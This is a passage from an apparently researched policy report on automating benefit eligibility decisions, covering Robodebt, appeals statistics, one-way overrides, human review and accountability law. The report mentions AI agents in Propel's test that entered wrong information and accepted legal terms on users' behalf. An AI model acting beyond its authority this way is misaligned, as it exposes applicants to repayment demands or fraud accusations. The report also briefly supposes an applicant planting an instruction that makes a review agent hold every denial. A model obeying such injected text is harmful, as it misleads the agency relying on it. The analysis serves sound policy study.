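The 2021 settlement had not taken this evidence into account, and the claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme. The Federal Court approved the deal on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, an average of A$3,800 each. Those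 who want their losses assessed individually will wait until at least mid-2028, almost nine years after the government's concession.

### Terms that call for judgment

Federal SNAP rules excuse someone who fails to meet a work requirement if she had "good cause". They mention illness, a household emergency and a lack of transport, but only as examples of circumstances beyond her control. Disability and hardship rules often leave similar room for judgment. An agency that wants an engine to apply such a term has to decide in advance which circumstances count.

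There are good arguments for deciding benefits by a published definition instead of a nurse's discretion. Two people with the same needs should get the same help, but under Arkansas's old system their help might have depended on which nurse they had. The state said that the nurses' discretion invited favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of this, but favouritism is hard to find when each decision rests on one person's impression. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that during the litigation a federal Medicaid official told the state it couldn't go back to letting nurses decide, because her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". A published definition also lets people predict whether they qualify.

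The legal objection to a closed list is that it changes an open-ended rule. If the engine accepts only illness, emergencies and transport problems, it refuses a woman who missed her hours because the police had closed her street, and the regulation doesn't support that refusal. In English and Australian law, an official with discretion generally may not apply a policy so rigidly that she ignores the individual case.

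Defining a term in code may also move the judgment to another step instead of removing it. Arkansas's algorithm always gave the same hours for the same answers, but a nurse still had to choose between scoring a three and a four. De Liban said people whose condition hadn't changed received very different scores from one assessment to the next. Fries said studies suggested this was rare.

A formula can also hide a choice about money. The Arkansas algorithm ranked people by need, but the state decided how many hours of care each level received. Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and justice, concludes in *Calculated Need* that home care algorithms are political and budgetary tools for controlling access to care.

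A reasonable compromise is to code only the cases that clearly help the applicant. If the file contains a hospital record for the day of the missed appointment, the engine can find good cause by itself. For any other explanation it returns "undetermined", and only a person can decide that the explanation isn't good enough.

### Limits on automation in Germany and Finland

German law draws a similar line. Since 2017, the general statute on administrative procedure has allowed a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A separate provision for social benefits is looser, allowing full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A need for judgment is an obvious reason, though this isn't stated in the provision. The agency must also consider important facts that the person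 reports and the automated process would miss. That duty would have covered Omega Young's explanation that she missed her appointment in Indiana because she was in the hospital.

Under a 2023 change to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the decision rules in advance, which excludes models that learn their own rules. Someone who gets an automated refusal must be able to ask the agency to reconsider it.

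Under the Finnish rule, a caseworker could decide that the home care worker and her flatmate are separate households, and the engine could handle the rest of the case. The rule's weakness is that the agency itself judges beforehand which cases need a person, and an agency short of staff may conclude that few do. A legislature can also remove discretion from a benefit so that computers can run it, as critics of the German rule have pointed out.

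### What caseworkers want from language models

A language model can read a letter about a missed appointment, so an agency might hope to give it the questions that a rules engine can't answer. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle this kind of work at a Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. The researchers, several of whom work there, had Meta's Llama 3.1 search case notes for progress towards each family's goals, such as a parent finding effective ways to control his anger.

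The models could help workers see which goals the notes covered and where a case had strayed from its plan, but they failed to detect the cases whose course depended on a social worker's trained judgment. Those were the cases where practitioners would have wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and child welfare is not benefits work, so a newer model might do better on a claim of good cause. But Moon and colleagues regard social work as interpretive and dependent on context, so they don't think better models would solve this problem. They conclude that language models should not replace caseworkers' decisions.

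In studies of older prediction tools, workers overrode bad recommendations or adjusted the inputs to get the result they wanted. Adjusted inputs are a risk with any engine that nobody can override, because a kind caseworker who can't change the outcome directly may change the recorded facts, which makes the decision trace false.

### Whether fixed errors are easier to correct

Supporters of coded rules can reply that an agency can at least correct a mistake in code for everyone at once.

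The Arkansas case supports this. When the company found the cerebral palsy error, it could identify hundreds of people whose hours were wrong. If individual nurses had misjudged the same people, nobody could have searched for them. Robodebt was also uniform, so the government could identify the debts that relied on averaging and refund hundreds of thousands of people.

Finding the error was much harder. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people in Arkansas had appealed against their cuts and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. The coding errors came to light only after the algorithm's designer testified in a lawsuit. In Idaho, the plaintiffs' lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts, and they and their paralegals worked over 2,000 hours. Tech Policy Press points out that winning an individual appeal doesn't change the algorithm, so the next person has to appeal against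 the same mistake.

Agencies do not always correct errors they know about. Recipients and journalists had explained the problem with averaging by early 2017, but the government kept using it for almost three more years. In Arkansas, officials discussed by email whether people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to the hours they lost because of the coding error. One official eventually wrote that compensating those people felt like the right thing to do.

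Publishing the code would make errors easier to find. The Royal Commission recommended that Australian agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. According to the Georgetown summary, no US government agency publishes the source code of its eligibility system.

### An override that works in one direction

An agency can also let people depart from the engine's result, but only in the applicant's favour. The possible outcomes run in this order:

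denial → review by a person → approval

An override may change a decision only in the claimant's favor, so nobody can use it to refuse someone the engine has found eligible. The agent may use it only to stop a denial and send the case to a caseworker. The caseworker may then approve the claim or increase the benefit, where the law allows it, and must record why. If the caseworker agrees with the engine, the denial goes out with the usual trace.

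Suppose the home care worker misses her interview and later uploads a note from the clinic where her son was being treated. The engine records a missed interview. The agent reads the note and holds the denial, and a caseworker accepts the explanation and books another date. If the agent has misread the note, or if an applicant has slipped in an instruction to hold every denial, the agency loses some caseworker time.

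If an agency has 10,000 proposed denials a month, the agent holds one in eight, and each takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 625 hours a month, which is the work of roughly four full-time employees. New applicants also wait longer for an answer, including some who would have been refused anyway.

Wrong approvals cost money as well, and states have to count them in their SNAP payment error rates. Federal rules generally require states to recover SNAP overpayments even when the agency caused them, so a caseworker's generous mistake may leave the household with a debt. An agency that wants the override only to help people would need a way to waive such debts, which for SNAP might take a change in federal rules.

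Idaho had something close to this arrangement. Its staff raised more than 60 percent of the automated budgets they reviewed. The court held that these reviews were not an adequate safeguard, because the state had no written criteria for an increase and many people needed a skilled advocate to get one. It ordered the state to write the criteria and ensure that everyone had a suitable person to help them. Without written criteria and suitable help, an override mostly benefits people who know how to ask for one.

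The 60 percent figure was also a sign that the formula might be wrong. An agency should count how often caseworkers override each rule. If they keep reversing denials under the same rule, the agency should suspend those denials until someone has compared the code with the statute. This works only if caseworkers may check decisions against the law itself, not just the agency's instructions. An official told to accept averaged income when reviewing a Robodebt case would have confirmed the debt.

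## Appeals and the errors they miss

A caseworker who reviews a proposed denial can stop a mistake before the denial goes out. After that, the denial usually stands unless the person denied objects. Contestability is that person's practical ability to get a wrong decision changed, and a legal right to appeal is only part of it.

### What an appeal takes besides a citation

Suppose the home care worker already receives SNAP and loses it because the agency counted a pay stub twice. The list of payments in the notice shows her the mistake if she can read the notice, which may not be in her first language.

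An appeal also takes time. Federal rules give her 90 days to ask for a hearing, but to keep her benefits in the meantime, she must usually ask before the termination takes effect, which may be only ten days after the agency mails the notice. The state then has 60 days to hold the hearing and decide, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program State Activity Report* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) sets a 45-day limit for local hearings, and she is entitled to a postponement. In New Mexico, SNAP appeals that went to a contested hearing in fiscal 2025 took an average of 57.8 days from request to decision, and Medicaid appeals took 63.2, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *Office of Fair Hearings Annual Report 2025* (2025).

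Whether someone appeals at all can depend on continued benefits, because two months is a long time to go without grocery money. But a person who loses the appeal must repay those benefits.

The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (CCLP), an advocacy group, reviewed SNAP hearing decisions from 2019 and found that claimants had represented themselves in 95 percent of them. CCLP's *SNAP report findings, part two* (2022) adds that Colorado's main legal aid provider had 65 attorneys for 750,000 people who qualified for its services.

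Sometimes a claimant can get a problem fixed without a hearing. NCOA's *How do I appeal a SNAP benefits decision?* describes two people whose local agency found and fixed the problem when they asked. In The Banner's *A Baltimore woman has had her food benefits cancelled repeatedly*, a woman named Cranfill got her benefits back unusually fast after requesting a hearing, and she believed the request was the reason.

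If a case reaches a hearing, the reviewer has to be able to examine the basis for the software's finding. In a 2025 decision posted by LARA, Michigan's licensing department, a judge reversed the closure of a woman's food assistance and her daughter's Medicaid because the welfare department had not shown that it followed its policy. Putting the burden of proof on the agency helps claimants, who can't easily prove what a program did. But the judge measured the closures against the welfare department's policy, and that test doesn't protect claimants when the policy itself is unlawful, as it was in Robodebt.

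### How many people appeal and how many win

Colorado's figures are unusual because they include the number of adverse decisions. In 2019, according to CCLP, the state denied SNAP to 65,000 applicants, reduced or ended benefits for 39,000 recipients, and opened 7,516 claims for repayment. It held 262 fair hearings, and claimants withdrew another 320 requests. So about one adverse decision in 190 led to a hearing or a withdrawn request. Claimants won fewer than 8 percent of the hearings, or about 20 cases out of more than 111,000 adverse decisions. Counties had probably settled some of the withdrawn cases in the claimant's favour, but nobody knows how many.

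Michigan's numbers are similar, though they come from different years. The state denied nearly 260,000 SNAP applications in 2025, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *State denied nearly 260,000 SNAP applications in Michigan last year*, and held roughly 800 SNAP hearings in fiscal 2023. Most people who don't appeal may well be ineligible, so a low appeal rate alone doesn't show that many errors go uncorrected.

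People who do get a hearing win fairly often in some states and almost never in others. These are USDA's figures for SNAP hearings in fiscal 2023:

| State | Agency's decision upheld | Agency's decision reversed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | 688 | 1,872 | 73% |
| California | 4,670 | 4,382 | 48% |
| Tennessee | 6,646 | 722 | 10% |
| Arkansas | 1,623 | 35 | 2% |
| Indiana | 991 | 6 | 1% |
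| All reporting states | 26,976 | 12,496 | 32% |

(New York, Pennsylvania and Wyoming are missing from the totals.)

The gap between Arizona and Indiana probably comes from differences in which cases agencies let reach a hearing, since Arizona surely didn't make mistakes a hundred times as often. An agency that concedes its weak cases early will win most of the rest. These concessions can't be seen on the federal form, because USDA's *FNS-366B Instructions* require states to report withdrawn requests in the same count as people who failed to show up.

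The national rate can also overstate improvements in accuracy. The share of decisions that hearings upheld rose from 59.7 percent in fiscal 2022 to 68.3 percent in 2023, but USDA's report has no 2022 hearing total for Tennessee. Without that state's 7,368 hearings in 2023, the share that year would be 63.3 percent.

Few hearing requests reach a judge. New Mexico's hearing office registered 8,090 requests in fiscal 2025, including 3,081 about SNAP and 2,754 about Medicaid eligibility, but its breakdown of contested hearings adds up to only 432. In Nebraska, 331 people requested hearings on Medicaid eligibility or disability in fiscal 2025. Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Fair Hearing Decisions* lists 251 requests as dismissed and 80 decisions as affirmed, which leaves no reversals. The agency may have made no mistakes, or it may have corrected them before a ruling and counted those cases as dismissals.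 TennCare conceded most of its appeals without a hearing, and those might not appear as reversals in a table like Nebraska's.

### What clearer letters change

Trials of denial notices are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from letters inviting people to claim benefits. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, sent different mailings to 35,050 people who had not claimed a US tax credit for low earners. More of them claimed it when the letter was simpler or showed the amount at stake.

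Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, ran an experiment with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP but didn't receive it. Over nine months, 6 percent of those sent nothing enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those sent a letter and 18 percent of those sent a letter and offered help applying. If denial notices work similarly, a clear one will prompt more people to appeal, and including a phone number that someone answers will prompt even more. But contesting a refusal is harder than accepting an invitation, so the effect may not be the same size.

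People who can't understand a refusal often apply again instead of appealing. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people whom SNAP agencies had rejected at least once. Vague explanations had left applicants guessing at what to fix when they reapplied. A second application may succeed, but it generally doesn't recover the months lost to a wrong refusal, and the agency's records won't show that the first decision was wrong.

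### Why winning appeals leaves most errors in place

Suppose an agency issues 100,000 denials and 5 percent of them are wrong. Of the 5,000 people wrongly denied, 2 percent appeal, and all of them win. (These figures are invented.) The calculation is:

errors corrected = denials × share wrong × share of those who appeal × share who win

That gives 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 1 = 100. The other 4,900 errors stand, although every appeal against a wrong denial succeeded. A better notice would raise the appeal rate:

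| Share of wrongly denied people who appeal | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 500 | 4,500 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Even a fivefold increase in appeals, which would be a remarkable result for a letter, leaves nine errors in ten.

The example also shows why the share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose 1 percent of the 95,000 people whom the agency rightly denied also appeal, and lose. Then 100 of 1,050 appeals succeed, or 9.5 percent. Now suppose a clearer notice raises the appeal rate among the wrongly denied to 10 percent and convinces half of the rightly denied appellants that the agency was right, so they don't appeal. Then 500 of 975 appeals succeed, or 51 percent. The agency makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, though the higher success rate makes it look much less accurate.

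Appeals can lead to many more corrections if the errors have a common cause. Suppose one badly coded rule produced 3,000 of the 5,000 wrong denials. About 60 of the 100 successful appeals would concern that rule. If someone notices the pattern and the agency reopens every case the rule affected, it corrects about 3,040 errors instead of 100, with no extra appeals.

### The automatic renewals of 2023

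The largest recent correction of wrongful Medicaid terminations came about after regulators found a pattern of errors directly, rather than inferring it from appeals. When states resumed Medicaid reviews in 2023, federal rules required them to first check data they already held, such as wage records, and renew anyone the data showed was eligible. A state could ask a person for more information only if the data left doubt, and could then end their coverage if they didn't reply.

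Many states' systems ran this check on households instead of individuals. According to PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people*, they flagged the whole family for more information and dropped everyone in it when nobody responded. The mistake mattered most for children, who can generally qualify at higher household incomes than their parents.

Suppose a mother of two has $3,000 a month in recorded wages, and the income limits (invented here) are $2,900 for her and $4,200 for her children. The state should renew the children's coverage automatically and send a form only about the mother. Instead, it sends one form for all three, and when she doesn't return it, the children lose coverage that the state's own data showed they were entitled to.

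A notice citing the missing form would have been accurate. The mother knew she hadn't returned it, so she had no reason to suspect that the state should never have needed it for her children. If she had appealed and won, the state might have restored her two children's benefits without changing the program.

On August 30, 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told every state by letter that it must decide each person's eligibility regardless of the rest of the household, according to the AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2023). CMS required the states to check whether their systems failed to do this and report back. Three weeks later, 30 had reported the fault, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). Kozminski's *29 States, D.C. Violate Medicaid Renewal Requirements* (2023)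 identifies them as 29 states and Washington, D.C. CMS made them pause procedural terminations for the people affected unless they could prevent the error another way, and said that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that the fault had affected more than 100,000 people, according to *Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled* (Becker's).

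Half a million people is 40 times the number of SNAP decisions that hearings reversed in fiscal 2023. The programs are different, but no plausible rise in individual appeals would have identified that many people in three weeks.

### Searching the citations for patterns

An agency that stores the grounds of each denial could look for such faults itself. It would need the provision and version applied, the facts, the source of each fact, the software release, and what eventually happened to the case. The search could run in four steps:

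1. Group the denials by provision and by the source of the fact that decided them.
2. In each group, work out what share of the challenged denials ended in the person's favour, and compare it with the agency's overall share.
3. Where a group stands out, draw a random sample of its denials that nobody challenged, and have staff decide those cases again.
4. If the same error turns up, suspend denials of that kind, correct the rule or the data, and reopen every case in the group.

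Suppose people win 10 percent of their appeals overall, but win 18 of the 40 appeals against denials that relied on one wage database. At the overall rate, they would win about four. Chance would almost never produce 18, so someone should check the database.

An agency can find the errors that appeals miss only if it records the cases it concedes. If it pays a claimant who then drops her appeal, and files the case as "withdrawn", it loses the best evidence of the error. It should also count people who reapply within a few months and are approved on the same facts.

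Some errors produce no cluster of appeals because nobody challenges them, so agencies need other ways to find them. They can watch for a jump in denials under a single rule after a software update. They can also test for contradictions in the records. In 2023, for example, a state could have searched for children who lost coverage over a missing form even though the income on file was below their limit. A third check is to review a random sample of all denials, which USDA requires for SNAP. In fiscal 2023, the case and procedural error rate for SNAP denials, suspensions and terminations was 44.5 percent, according to *Visualizing SNAP Performance Indicators*. That rate includes procedural faults in decisions that may have been right, so it doesn't mean that 44.5 percent of those people were eligible.

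Publishing the counts would let outsiders search too. New York City's *SNAP Case Rejections by NYS WMS Rejection Code and HOH Ethnicity* reports 9,884 rejections for excess earned income from October to December 2025, broken down by the ethnicity of the head of household. The city's *SNAP Case Rejections by NYS WMS Rejection Code* does the same for people with disability accommodations. These tables would be far more useful with a column for rejections the city later overturned.

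### Whether the duty would reward delay and paperwork denials

When only denials must cite their grounds, denying a claim takes more work than the alternatives. An agency could avoid that work by leaving a claim undecided or discouraging people from applying. It could also meet the duty by denying people over a missing form, which is the easiest ground to cite. States already have financial reasons to shrink their rolls. NewsNation's *SNAP error rates* (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that, because of the new cost share, some states will reduce or end SNAP benefits for about 300,000 people.

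Delay is hard to challenge. The woman who won her hearing in Michigan had also applied for state disability aid in June 2025, but the judge dismissed that part of her case because the department had not yet made a decision and was still within its time limit. Only five of New Mexico's 432 contested hearings concerned delay, compared with 117 for denials and 101 for closures. The main defence against delay is SNAP's deadlines of 30 and 7 days, which USDA expects states to meet for 95 percent of applications. But according to *Application Processing Timeliness*, a state can count as compliant when the applicant caused the delay, for example by missing an interview, so an agency that schedules interviews badly might benefit.

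A stronger rule would treat an overdue claim as a denial, so that the agency has to send a notice stating which fact is missing and who must supply it. Medicaid law comes close by giving people a hearing when the state doesn't act on their claim with reasonable promptness. If the software can return "undetermined", the deadline must still apply to those cases, or the agency could leave them undecided indefinitely.

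When people are discouraged from applying, there is no decision to examine, so an agency has to measure discouragement with data from outside its case records. USDA publishes a Program Access Index for each state, based on SNAP participation and the number of people with low incomes. In Colorado, an average of 61.1 percent of people near or below the poverty line were enrolled in SNAP from 2015 to 2019, according to CCLP. A sharp fall in participation, like Arizona's, is a reason to investigate whether the agency turned people away, though it doesn't prove that it did.

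Paperwork denials are already common. The Louisiana Department of Health's *SNAP* tables show that in one month of fiscal 2026, 74 percent of the state's SNAP closures were for procedural reasons. The most common cause was a periodic report that the household had not completed. *Paperwork Burdens Cost One in Eight Working-Age SNAP Recipients Their Benefits* (Gupta, Waxman and Karpman, 2025) bases the estimate in its title on a national survey from December 2024.

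These figures also weaken the objection somewhat. Medicaid requires specific citations and SNAP does not, yet most Medicaid terminations and, in Louisiana, most SNAP closures are for paperwork reasons. Agencies evidently rely on such reasons whether or not they have to cite a regulation. Still, no agency has adopted the full safeguard, and nobody has measured how an agency would respond to it.

The best countermeasure is to make a paperwork denial as hard to issue as any other. The agency would have to cite its request for the missing document and its search for it, and also show that it needed the document and could not find the same fact in its own records. The agency should also keep the same decision trace for approvals and pending claims as for denials. An engine can produce all three with almost no extra work, which gives the agency much less reason to prefer one outcome over another.

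### Software that works for the applicant

Some organisations are using AI to keep people from losing benefits over paperwork. Kern Family Health Care, a Medicaid health plan in California, uses a voice program called "Angelica", made by Careforce, to call members when their coverage is due for renewal. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* reports that the program speaks more than 30 languages and books appointments with staff, who check the forms. One member, Vanessa Barahona, had ignored her renewal packet until Angelica phoned her in Spanish. When the appointment clashed with her cleaning job, the program booked another.

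The plan has spent about $370,000 on the software, Angelica, which made more than 800,000 calls in well under a year, at about 46 cents a call. The plan estimates that using employees would have cost $2.4 million. In April 2026, 94.9 percent of members due for renewal kept their coverage. That rate is high, but no one can say how much Angelica contributed, because the plan reported no comparison group of members who received no calls, and staff and county workers were also helping people in the same building. The plan also earns money from each member who stays. County officials still decide who is eligible, so an error by Angelica could make someone lose an appointment but could not directly deny them coverage.

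Other agents fill in the application itself. Propel, which makes an app for benefit recipients, describes its test of leading agents in *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* The agents found the right website, started a SNAP application, uploaded documents, and noticed discrepancies. They also entered wrong information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. A false statement on an application can lead to a demand for repayment or an accusation of fraud. In Colorado, more than 65 percent of people accused of deliberately breaking SNAP rules signed away their right to a hearing and accepted disqualification for at least a year, according to CCLP.

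Automated applications can also overwhelm agencies. In 2015, Intuit's TurboTax began faxing SNAP applications for its users, listing the company as their authorised representative. Some of the applications states received contained only symbols. USDA issued emergency guidance, and Intuit shut the service down by January 30. Propel proposes that agents prepare applications but never sign them, that users review every fact affecting eligibility, and that agencies mark these cases to track how often they are denied.

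Software might help most after a denial. Jo and colleagues gave ten participants a sample rejection letter and a chatbot built on GPT-4o and a state policy manual. Participants liked its explanations, and one thought it could help people find the problem and appeal or reapply. Another wanted it to cite the part of the regulations behind each answer. The group was small and well educated, and the study didn't test whether the chatbot helped anyone win an appeal.

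A chatbot can do little with a letter that gives only "income too high" as the reason. If the letter also listed the counted income, the household size, the limit and the sources, the chatbot could redo the calculation and ask the home care worker whether she received three payments that month. But five of the ten participants accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them. If it wrongly told her that the agency was right, she would probably not appeal.

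## Who decides and who answers for a wrong denial

The home care worker could get her benefits back on appeal without anyone establishing whose mistake it was. Suppose a vendor's agent counts one of her pay stubs twice, a caseworker with a long queue approves the denial, and the agency sends the notice. The vendor built the agent on another company's language model, and the legislature had cut the budget for checking the agent's work. Someone who asks which of them is accountable may want to know who had the legal authority to decide, who has to explain the decision, who has to repair the harm, or who can lose money or a job over it.

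### Four senses of accountability

| Party | Authority to decide | Duty to explain | Duty to repair | Exposure to sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker | Approves the denial for the agency | Records her reasons and may have to testify | Can reopen the case, but doesn't pay | Discipline by her employer |
| Agency | Holds the legal power | Must send the notice and defend it at a hearing | Must restore the lost benefits | Court orders and loss of federal money |
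| Software vendor | None | Whatever its contract requires | Usually has to fix the software | Contract penalties and sometimes a lawsuit |
| Model developer | None | Owes documentation to its customers at most | Owes her nothing | Loss of customers |
| Legislature | Decides who may decide | Answers to the public | Can vote for compensation | Elections |

The agent isn't in the table because software can't hold a legal duty. Propel starts from the same premise about agents that work for applicants. It concludes that, for now, they belong with people who help with an application without taking on liability, rather than with tax preparers and legal representatives, who take on some.

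Every column has someone in it, but some of the harm isn't covered by any of them. SNAP rules require a state to restore benefits that it wrongly withheld, generally going back no more than twelve months. If the home care worker bought food on a credit card or fell behind on her rent, those rules don't require anyone to reimburse her. No one has to tell her why the agent counted the stub twice, either. The caseworker doesn't know, the vendor answers to the agency, and the developer answers to the vendor.

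The caseworker is the easiest person to blame, although she had the least say in the system's design. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Who may decide a SNAP or Medicaid claim

American law reserves much of the authority over eligibility decisions for public employees. When states began running unemployment insurance in the 1930s, payments arrived weeks late and critics blamed political appointees. In 1939 Congress required states to hire program staff on merit, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025).

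Congress added a similar rule for food stamps, now called SNAP, in 1977. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), which oversees the program, only merit employees may interview applicants, decide whether they qualify and for how much, or make changes that could affect either. Other workers may enter data only if they have no contact with the household and the fields could not affect eligibility or the benefit amount.

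That rule may be loosening. In March 2025, the federal personnel office advised states that they could staff programs as they saw fit unless another law required a specific method. SNAP has such a law. USDA Food and Nutrition Service officials wrote in a May 14 memo, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), that they were still reviewing how the advice fits with it. Meanwhile, a state can apply to run a demonstration project in which other workers certify applicants. The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, argues in *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity* that SNAP's rules are too complex for anyone but trained, nonpartisan employees.

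The USDA Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) covers software in separate guidance, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program -- Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025). A state must notify FNS if it uses a fixed-rule bot for any of several listed tasks. It needs advance approval to use AI, which would include a decision agent. Its request must cover the effects on program access and on merit employees' duties, and describe how someone could audit an individual action by the software during an appeal.

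Most of the listed bots leave the decision to a person. Georgia's bot fills in some recertification cases and flags mismatches for a worker to review. Texas's bot goes further: when death records match the eligibility system perfectly, it updates the case of a person who lived alone and triggers a notice of adverse action. Ending a dead person's benefits takes no judgment, but someone a clerk wrongly recorded as dead could also receive the notice.

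Ho and colleagues discuss a federal study that interpreted the SNAP rules as requiring a worker to make the final decision in every case. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the Texas bot. The automation memo doesn't settle the matter and, like other such guidance, lacks the force of law.

In a 2013 rule, the federal government took the position that deciding Medicaid eligibility is "inherently governmental", meaning that public bodies must do it. It has also promoted automation. By May 2024, 48 states could decide applications in real time, and 28 of them had mostly automated those decisions. The two positions are consistent if a rules engine counts as the agency's tool and the agency is responsible for the result.

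The clearest ban on automated decisions is in unemployment insurance, where 2021 guidance from the Department of Labor prohibits automated findings of fraud or overpayment. However, a 2012 department handbook allows automated decisions on some other issues when the facts "lead to only one conclusion".

### Federal AI rules and New York's law

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-21, a memorandum on the use of AI by federal agencies. It treats AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, which can include decisions about access to benefits. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless they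 obtained a waiver.

The memorandum binds only federal agencies. It covers the Social Security Administration but not Michigan's welfare department, even though the federal government currently pays for the SNAP benefits the state distributes.

In an earlier plan, the federal health department (HHS, 2024) recommended that states using AI in benefit programs assess its risks and keep people in control. The recommendations were never mandatory, and they have been mostly of historical interest since January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for them.

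As signed in December 2024, New York's LOADinG Act barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review. Amendments in early 2025 replaced much of the text with an inventory of AI systems and a duty to disclose software used in employment decisions, and they seem to have removed the review requirement for benefits. Even the original version might not have covered most SNAP denials, because counties and New York City decide those claims.

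### Limits on automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The German and Finnish rules on automated benefit decisions rely on the last exception.

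In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by adding a caseworker at the end. A lender in Germany had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow could count as the decision, even if a caseworker signs the denial letter.

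The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk benefit systems. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. The agency must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assess its effects on fundamental rights. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, until December 2027. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so an agency that breaks the rules might not be fined at all.

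### The argument for human review

These laws differ in detail, but most of them rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Software will get some denials wrong.
2. A person who looks at the same cases can tell which ones.
3. She has the time, records and authority to stop them.
4. Because she answers for the decision, she will do so.
5. Requiring her approval will therefore prevent wrong denials.

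Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require (Green, 2021).

Some of the evidence comes from experiments by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, who asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they judged both its accuracy and their own poorly. The results may overstate the problem, because caseworkers know their field much better than online recruits do.

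Time is a more practical obstacle to meaningful review. HHS warned about workplaces that set too fast a pace for it or penalise employees for questioning the software. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals could create such a pace. According to Ho and colleagues, the state's tool reportedly cuts the time to reach a determination from several hours to five minutes. Officials say that a person reviews every decision, but a referee could hardly read a long transcript in that time.

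A reviewer may also lack the authority to disagree. In Michigan, staff made some of the false fraud findings. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* explains that those employees applied the same decision trees as the software. They had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

### Whether reviewers shield the software from blame

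Green's second objection is that human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty tool. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the caseworker who reviews every case. When something goes wrong, the vendor can say that its product only made a recommendation, and the agency can say that the caseworker misused it. If the caseworker couldn't realistically have caught the error, requiring her approval protects the people who chose and built the software but does little for the applicant.

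Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues found contrary evidence at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. These were trained staff handling real calls, and they had information from the callers that the score didn't reflect.

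Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. That weakens the claim that people defer more to software than to human experts, though they may still defer too much to both.

Benefit workers sometimes trust software too little. After Connecticut gave its SNAP staff a bot to prepare renewals, the average time to a decision rose. Ho and colleagues report that officials blamed poor training, which they said led workers to distrust the bot and repeat its checks. In one state, some workers thought the bot's requests for review came from a colleague who was shirking.

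The evidence suggests that review works best when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't and has time to use it. An agency can also measure how well its own reviewers do. It could plant 200 denials that it knows to be wrong among the proposed ones, and remove them before any notices go out. If reviewers stopped 60, they would be catching about 30 percent of such errors, give or take six points. The number of wrong denials that still reach people is:

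wrong denials sent = proposed denials × share wrong × (1 − share caught)

With 10,000 proposed denials, 5 percent of them wrong, the agency would still send 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 350.

Green would require evidence of this kind before an agency could use the system. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show that its plan for oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would put the burden on the institution that chose the software. It would also take time, which an agency with a backlog of hungry applicants may not have.

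### Whether a citation helps the reviewer

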